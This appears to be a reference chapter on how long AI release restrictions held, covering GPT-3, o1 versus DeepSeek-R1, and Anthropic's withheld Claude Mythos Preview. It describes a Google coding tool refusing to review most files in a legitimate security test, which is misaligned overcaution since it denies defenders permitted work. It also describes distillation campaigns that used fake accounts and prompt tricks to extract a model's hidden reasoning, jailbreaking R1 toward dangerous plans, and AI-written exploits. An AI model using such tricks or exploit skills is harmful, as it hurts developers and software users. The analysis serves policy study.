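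OpenAI's release decisions widened the gap. The company released a series of smaller GPT-2 models, and by August anyone could download one about half the size of the full model, but it offered no smaller version of GPT-3 for download.

Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that other companies had built before OPT-175B, and none had made the weights widely available. In 2019, several groups held back their copies of GPT-2 out of concern about misuse or respect for OpenAI's request. By 2021, a company that had spent millions of dollars on a model also had a commercial reason to keep it private, which probably made the restraint last longer. Meta and BigScience ended it by releasing their models' weights because they wanted researchers to have them.

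Meanwhile, the cost of building such models kept falling. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A developer who corrected this could match GPT-3 with about a third of the computation. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about a quarter of GPT-3's computation by the formula above. The smallest version of GPT-2 has become almost trivial to rebuild. Willison (2024) described how the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of that size in 90 minutes for $20.

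A longer delay did not necessarily prevent much more misuse. Throughout those years, a spammer could use GPT-2 for free or try to get an account with OpenAI, and from February 2022 could download GPT-NeoX-20B. The API let OpenAI block abusive customers and also made it more expensive to generate large volumes of text. Cottier estimated that a skilled user could generate 150 million English words in a day for $240 by running BLOOM on rented processors, while the same amount from GPT-3 would have cost $4,000.

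## OpenAI's o1: an undisclosed training method matched in four months

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings, but outsiders still needed about two years to get the weights of a comparable model. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1, a language model it announced in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with results similar to o1's in mathematics and programming, and described its training method in a paper.

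### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

o1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text, the chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens on a hard problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. o1 learned to break problems into steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one wasn't working. Its results improved with more of this training, and also with more time to think about each question.

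OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each problem. ChatGPT users could immediately try a weaker early version, o1-preview, which scored about 45%.

OpenAI did not say what it rewarded when training o1, which algorithm it used or what data it trained on, and it kept the weights private. It published a few full chains of thought as examples but showed users only a summary written by the model.

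OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's full reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model was not trained to keep its reasoning polite or within the rules, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. He disliked the decision because developers could no longer see how the model had handled their prompts.

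The announcement gave no separate reason for withholding the method or the weights. Since OpenAI's motives were at least partly commercial, o1 is a better test of how long a secret lasts than of whether a restriction prevents misuse.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Researchers elsewhere had to guess at the method. Some tried search procedures like those in game-playing programs, some had several models work together, and some trained a separate model to score each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that none of these approaches had matched o1's general reasoning.

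DeepSeek used a simpler method. It started with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. A program compared the model's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran its code for programming problems on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network as the grader because the model being trained might learn to exploit its errors.

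The training algorithm, which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in earlier work, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

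Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get only 0.58, and the wrong one would get −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a question the model usually gets wrong.

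Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. The formula caps the gain from changing the model in any one update and penalises drifting far from a reference copy. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

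If all four answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start. At that rate, four attempts at a question would include at least one correct answer about half the time, and 16 attempts would do so 93% of the time. (Real questions vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.)

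Guo and colleagues called the model R1-Zero. Over thousands of training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in a later version of the paper), close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported in September. When R1-Zero answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of either.

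R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above a newer version of o1. It did worse than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledged that it had improved little at software engineering. R1 therefore matched o1 mainly in competition mathematics and programming.

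The four months run from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September to R1's release. DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December version of o1, so it matched OpenAI's best released version of o1 about a month after that version came out. But DeepSeek's researchers had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics before September, and they may have had a similar project under way by then.

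### How cheaply the ability spread

DeepSeek also used R1 to write training examples for smaller models. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on these examples and released the resulting models. The 7-billion-parameter version, small enough for a laptop, scored 55.5% on AIME, more than o1-preview had scored four months earlier. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's examples worked better than training it directly with reinforcement learning.

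In *s1*, which appeared in the same month as R1, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the least training that would produce a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models answer them. Unlike OpenAI, Google let users see its model's reasoning, so the researchers could save it along with the answers.

They then cut the collection to 1,000 examples. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could solve, then chose from the rest to cover 50 fields and favour long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. At an illustrative $3 per processor-hour, that cost about $20, excluding the experiments and the training of Qwen and Gemini.

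The researchers also made the model think for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning when it was about to finish, and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the word and found three. This method raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but the gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could trap the model in a loop.

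| Model | Weights public | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | No | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| o1, as announced in September 2024 | No | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's examples | Yes | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| The same model after s1 training, with "Wait" | Yes | 56.7% | 59.6% |

The s1 model went from solving eight of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME to solving 17. This is a big improvement, but with so few problems, small differences between models in that column mean little.

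The choice of examples mattered much more than their number. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the best 1,000, while training on 1,000 random ones gave much worse results. The researchers' automatic grader marked nearly half of Gemini's answers in the final set wrong, so the model seems to have learned how to work through problems more than the solutions themselves. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the s1 experiment, concludes that the reasoning ability was already latent in the pretrained weights.

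### Why an open-weight model can improve after release

Alibaba had released the Qwen model before the s1 researchers began. At that point, it would have scored poorly to moderately on the AIME. A few months later, the researchers made the same downloaded model much better at the exam by training it on a small set of examples, and Alibaba had no control over whether they did so.

A developer that tests a model before publishing the weights therefore measures what people can do with it using current methods. If someone later finds a better method, anyone with a copy can apply it. The developer of a closed model can apply it too, but can test the improved model before deciding who gets it.

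s1 showed this for mathematics and science questions, not for hacking or weapons, and the improvement has limits. The model gained 30 percentage points on AIME but only about 11 on GPQA, probably because science questions depend more on facts that the model either knows or doesn't. Still, better reasoning can help with harmful tasks. Guo and colleagues warned that people could trick R1 into producing dangerous plans, such as for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning made such plans more workable.

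### How distillation works and what it transfers

Like Alpaca, s1 and DeepSeek's small models relied on distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to predict the saved replies of a stronger model (the teacher) token by token.

This is why OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning mattered. If the teacher's reply includes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the student can learn from each token how to approach the problem. An AIME answer alone is just a whole number from 0 to 999, which gives the student almost no information about how to find it.

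Distillation can transfer a lot of the teacher's skill, but the student also depends on what it already knows. The Qwen model trained on R1's examples came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, from a starting point probably more than 50 points behind. On GPQA it was still nine points behind, although the original gap was only about 22. (The starting scores are for Qwen's instruction-trained version and may differ a little from those of the model DeepSeek used.)

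The student does not automatically receive the teacher's safeguards. It may learn some refusals if they appear in the saved replies, but a distiller has little reason to keep them. Distillation also doesn't copy the monitoring and account checks that a company runs around its model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported a more worrying result from the company's own research, which found that distillation could help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved exchanges said little about those subjects. The report gave no figures for this effect, so its size is hard to judge.

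### Whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, according to Anthropic. The website dearhueman reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February 2026 memo to members of the US House of Representatives.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the most detailed public accusation about R1 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* They wrote that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to produce training data for models including R1. They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained this way.

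The advisory's list of the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and its sister model V3 includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1, but not o1. Most of the others, such as Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out after January 2025 and could only have helped with later versions. The advisory is therefore evidence that DeepSeek used American models, but not that it obtained o1's reasoning.

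DeepSeek's own account does not rule out some distillation from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said they had not deliberately added such answers in the final phase of that training. In the first version of the paper, they also mentioned prompting unnamed "models" for detailed answers when they collected R1's readable examples. But R1-Zero was trained without those examples and still came close to o1 on AIME. Distillation may have made DeepSeek's work cheaper, but checkable rewards probably explain most of the improvement in mathematics.

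### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Anthropic published much larger numbers for its own models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

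Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods and other account data.

In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported a further accusation by Anthropic, that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, and said Alibaba had used the results to train several versions of Qwen.

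Hiding a model's reasoning did not fully protect it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

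Only Anthropic can see most of the evidence, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and says the campaigns help justify them. The US agencies' advisory supports the general accusation but does not make clear how much of its evidence came from the American companies.

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded by the time it published. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

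The Chinese government replied more directly. Its foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Its commerce ministry argued that distillation is common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). This is a fair point about the technique, and Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate in general. But in Xinhua's report the ministry did not address the fake accounts, which are the main difference between the alleged campaigns and ordinary distillation.

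Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Keeping a model from the public protects it from distillation better than hiding its reasoning does, because outsiders cannot collect its replies.

### What imitators gain from knowing that something is possible

Unlike the DreamBooth paper, which described its method in full, OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave outsiders a target score, a general approach and evidence that using more computing power on that approach kept improving the results.

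That knowledge can change whether a project seems worth funding. Suppose a company could develop a reasoning model for $5 million and would gain $20 million if it worked. If the company thinks the chance of success is 10%, the expected gain is only $2 million, so it shouldn't fund the project. If a rival's success raises that chance to 50%, the expected gain is $10 million, twice the cost. These numbers are invented, but Cottier found a similar effect with GPT-3, whose publicity sped up other companies' projects more than the published details did.

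After o1, researchers whose reinforcement learning experiment failed had good reason to think that they had only chosen the wrong version of the idea, whereas before they might have concluded that the whole idea was wrong.

Imitators still need the means to use this knowledge. DeepSeek had a strong base model, experienced researchers and a suitable algorithm. Guo and colleagues note that this later stage of training needs little computing power compared with training the base model. This is probably the main reason o1's lead lasted months while GPT-3's lasted years. Imitators of o1 could improve a model that already existed, whereas imitators of GPT-3 had to pay for a huge new one.

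DeepSeek was already working on related methods, so nobody can say how long it would have taken to match o1 without OpenAI's announcement. After DeepSeek published its method and weights, other researchers no longer had to guess how such a model could be trained. The s1 researchers soon made an improved version, s1.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that they replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's.

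## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld for its hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing attacks that used them. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models.

Anthropic wanted to use its delay to reduce a risk by giving defenders time to repair flaws, whereas OpenAI had mostly used the GPT-2 delay to study a risk. The value of Anthropic's restriction therefore depends on how long it lasted and how many flaws defenders repaired.

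### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability that the model found in FFmpeg, free software that many services use to process video.

FFmpeg divides each frame of some videos into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table means "no slice". Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. But if someone makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is number 65,535, and FFmpeg mistakes an empty position for part of that slice. It then writes outside the memory it should be using and crashes. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million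 times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain one. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and could run the program to test suspected flaws. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

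The model's ability to write exploits was a bigger change. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as a primary reason for the restricted release.

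The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

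### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. They used it through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, so they did not need copies of the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

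Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would spread before long, and that defending the world's software "might take years". If both forecasts were right, most repairs would come too late. The project therefore made most sense as a way to protect the most important software first.

Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog I've done some things, a programmer suspected that the model was too expensive to offer widely. Either claim could be partly true without making the model any less dangerous.

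### The unauthorised use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

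Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group apparently did no harm with the model. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* described their tasks as harmless, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they said they were curious. SiliconANGLE reported that they also avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, the risk of detection limited what they did even after the access controls failed. A criminal group might have taken that risk, though, and two weeks would have been long enough to find and keep some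 exploits.

The model's weights did not leak, although headlines called this a leak. The group sent requests to the model on servers it did not control. Whoever ran those servers could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do to people who had LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

The cause of the failure was much the same as with LLaMA. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so "it was bound to happen". He also said that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That worry is reasonable, but he offered no evidence for it.

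Restricting access also kept the model from some defenders. The Discord group was using it before the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, was, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The restriction might prevent little misuse if people could already do the same work with other models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the main point of dispute and notes that the security expert Bruce Schneier had dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt.

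Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, published the best-known test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort showed code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised to eight small, cheap models, several of them open-weight. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a number so large that the program treats it as both too low and too high. Only one model explained it fully, and another declared the code secure.

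This is a much easier task than Mythos Preview's, which was to find the flaw in an entire operating system. Fort had already picked out the right function, explained what it was for and asked about security problems.

A follow-up test found that the models also often reported flaws in safe code. After a critic tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort showed that code to six models, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the code was now safe, while three reported a flaw every time. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contained flaws, a model that flagged every function would find all ten, but someone would also have to check 9,990 false alarms.

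Fort acknowledged that the experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own, but argued that the software around a model can narrow the search and remove false alarms, so a cheap model may be good enough. AISLE's *System Over Model* later gave this some support. The company's new tool scanned whole codebases without being told where to look, and it detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model. FreeBSD's maintainers also confirmed some new bugs it had found. AISLE built the tool after Anthropic had published the FreeBSD flaw and knew what it hoped to detect, so the new bugs are better evidence than that flaw. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

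*Will It Mythos?* describes a test somewhere between these two. The programmer collected nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and checked that several other models could identify each one when pointed directly at it. Each model then received the faulty file and the rest of the source code, but no hint about what was wrong. The best models that completed the test, including GPT-5.5 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4, each found only four of the nine. Gemma found one of its four during extra attempts after its software had crashed.

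That is a large drop from recognising all nine, but the comparison with Mythos Preview isn't quite fair to the other models. The programmer chose the flaws because Mythos Preview had found them, so its score had to be nine out of nine. The test also leaves out any flaw that Mythos Preview missed but another model would have caught. For most files, each of the other models had only one attempt, while Anthropic had run Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD alone. A model that finds a flaw in only 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300 independent attempts.

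Spending on searches makes it hard to tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The number in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 level. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, but also with a great deal of free usage. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many searches.

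Partners' experiences varied. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved mainly on their ability to tell which flaws were real and serious.

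The evidence for Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index and placed the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The 90% range is wide, at three to 13 months, but even a three-month lead means that people could not easily get the withheld capability elsewhere in April.

### When other models caught up

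OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, was Mythos Preview's first close rival. Some people concluded that the two models were equally good at hacking and that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because people confused two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early tests used a weaker version than the one Anthropic had given its partners, and others were too easy to show a difference between the models.

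AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* supports this explanation. In the first round of tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six, as well as a second simulated network that no other model had completed. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, but the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

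Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By the autumn, two newer models had arguably caught up.

| Model | When others could use it | Time since 7 April | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
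| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, closed) | April 2026 | Under a month | Matched the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI, open-weight) | Around the start of September | About five months | "Mythos-class" at hacking, according to Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | October; weights in November | About seven months | Matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

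Anthropic claimed in a report that GLM-5.3 has Mythos-class hacking abilities (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. But the claim also reduced the lead that Anthropic could boast of, and Lambert, who supports open-weight models, agreed with it. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures" (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

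AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, the April version, so an open-weight model could have matched Mythos Preview earlier.

The Kimi results come from three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's older ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

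So for someone who needed the weights, the delay was about five to seven months. That is close to the four to seven months AISI had measured in July for older models, even though Mythos Preview was a much larger advance. The delay was shorter for someone who could use a closed model and get around its safeguards.

### From a withheld model to withheld uses

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a stronger model to the public. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, explained that it came in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had safeguards that blocked hacking, while approved security researchers could use Claude Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities.

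Most customers don't want to break into anything, so this arrangement restricts far fewer of them than withholding the whole model. But it depends on software that can recognise a harmful request, and a defender's request to find flaws looks much the same as an attacker's. *Will It Mythos?* reports that one of Google's coding tools refused to examine eight of the nine files. Rewording the request didn't help, and the programmer had to pay for another way to use Google's models.

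On 6 October, Anthropic tried to solve this by launching a larger user verification programme with three levels of access. Security professionals apply for the level that suits their work, and the safeguards then block fewer of their requests. The programme covered Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's other leading models, and the original Glasswing members moved into one of its levels.

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin. Such a rule excludes foreign defenders as well as attackers, and much of the software that American companies rely on has maintainers in other countries.

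### How many flaws defenders repaired

When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. This was partly because human experts checked the most serious flaws before Anthropic reported them, to avoid swamping maintainers with false alarms. In a sample of 198 reports, the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

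Some repairs came quickly. Mozilla said on 21 April that it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. For Firefox users, the restriction probably worked as Anthropic hoped, because Mozilla made these repairs months before an open-weight model of similar ability appeared.

Elsewhere, finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a critical review of Anthropic's public list by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4% after seven months. At about 30 fixes a month, the remaining flaws would take more than 13 years to fix.

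Mozilla has paid engineers, so its 271 repairs don't show how well volunteers coped. A repair also protects people only once they install it. Until then, attackers can compare the old and new code to identify the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn recently repaired flaws into exploits.

Anthropic's budget may have helped people find flaws more than it helped them fix them. The company offered up to 25 times as much in free usage as it donated to open-source groups. Partners could use the model to write fixes as well as find flaws, but a volunteer still had to read each fix, test it and check that it broke nothing else. More money for maintainers might have improved security more than another few thousand flaw reports.

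In Commey's model, described at the start of this reference, a head start helps defenders little if they work much more slowly than their adversaries catch up. This may be true of Project Glasswing for software that volunteers maintain, though not for a well-funded browser. Restricting Mythos Preview for longer would not have changed this much, because Anthropic could not stop Zhipu AI or Moonshot AI from publishing their own models.

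### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Reported hacks increased in October 2026, soon after GLM-5.3 became available. So many critical vulnerabilities were reported that month that some people called it "Black October". Lambert wrote that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise, and described strained emergency teams and a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

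A rise in reported vulnerabilities can be good news, though, because it may mean that defenders are finding them first. Cryptocurrency companies also suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

Lambert had argued earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

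Lambert also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and then profit from the files. These extra steps may be one reason a model that can write exploits doesn't immediately cause a wave of successful attacks.

The timing of the autumn attacks fits the idea that Anthropic's restriction postponed some harm. If criminals had received Mythos Preview in April, they could have started five months earlier, when defenders had repaired almost nothing. The restriction could have postponed harm even though GLM-5.3 caused no immediate disaster, because by September Mozilla and others had fixed some of the flaws an attacker would have found in April.

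But the timing alone doesn't show that the attackers needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview. A weaker, cheaper model may be enough against a company with poor security. In its July tests, AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model that was much worse at the task. For an attacker who tries thousands of poorly protected companies, a model's price may matter more than its skill. If most of the autumn attacks were of this sort, withholding Mythos Preview didn't delay them and couldn't have prevented them.

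Without knowing which models the attackers used, if any, nobody can tell from the October reports how much harm the restriction postponed.

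## How long restriction lasted in each case, and why

Outsiders usually got around a restriction within two weeks if they needed only some missing code or a copy of the weights. If they had to train a comparable model themselves, it usually took months or years.

A restriction can also end on the developer's own schedule. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai (Zhipu AI's name outside China) would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them.

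| Case | Withheld | Available to outsiders | What ended the restriction | Delay | Documented misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Full model, data, training code | Paper, smaller versions | Two students built a replica | 6 months | None known |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights | Paper with settings, API | Meta gave OPT-175B to approved researchers | 23 months, or about 33 by a stricter test | None known with open substitutes by March 2023, outside research |
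| DreamBooth (2022) | Code | Paper with the recipe | A programmer rebuilt it | 11 days | Many models that imitate celebrities, most tagged with another method |
| NovelAI (2022) | Weights, code | Paid website | An intruder stole them | 3 days | Piracy |
| LLaMA (2023) | Weights, except for approved applicants | Paper, code to run the model | A recipient apparently leaked them | 7 days | A hate-speech chatbot, automated dating messages |
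| Miqu (2024) | Weights, except for a few customers | Nothing | A customer's employee leaked a copy | About 4 months | None known |
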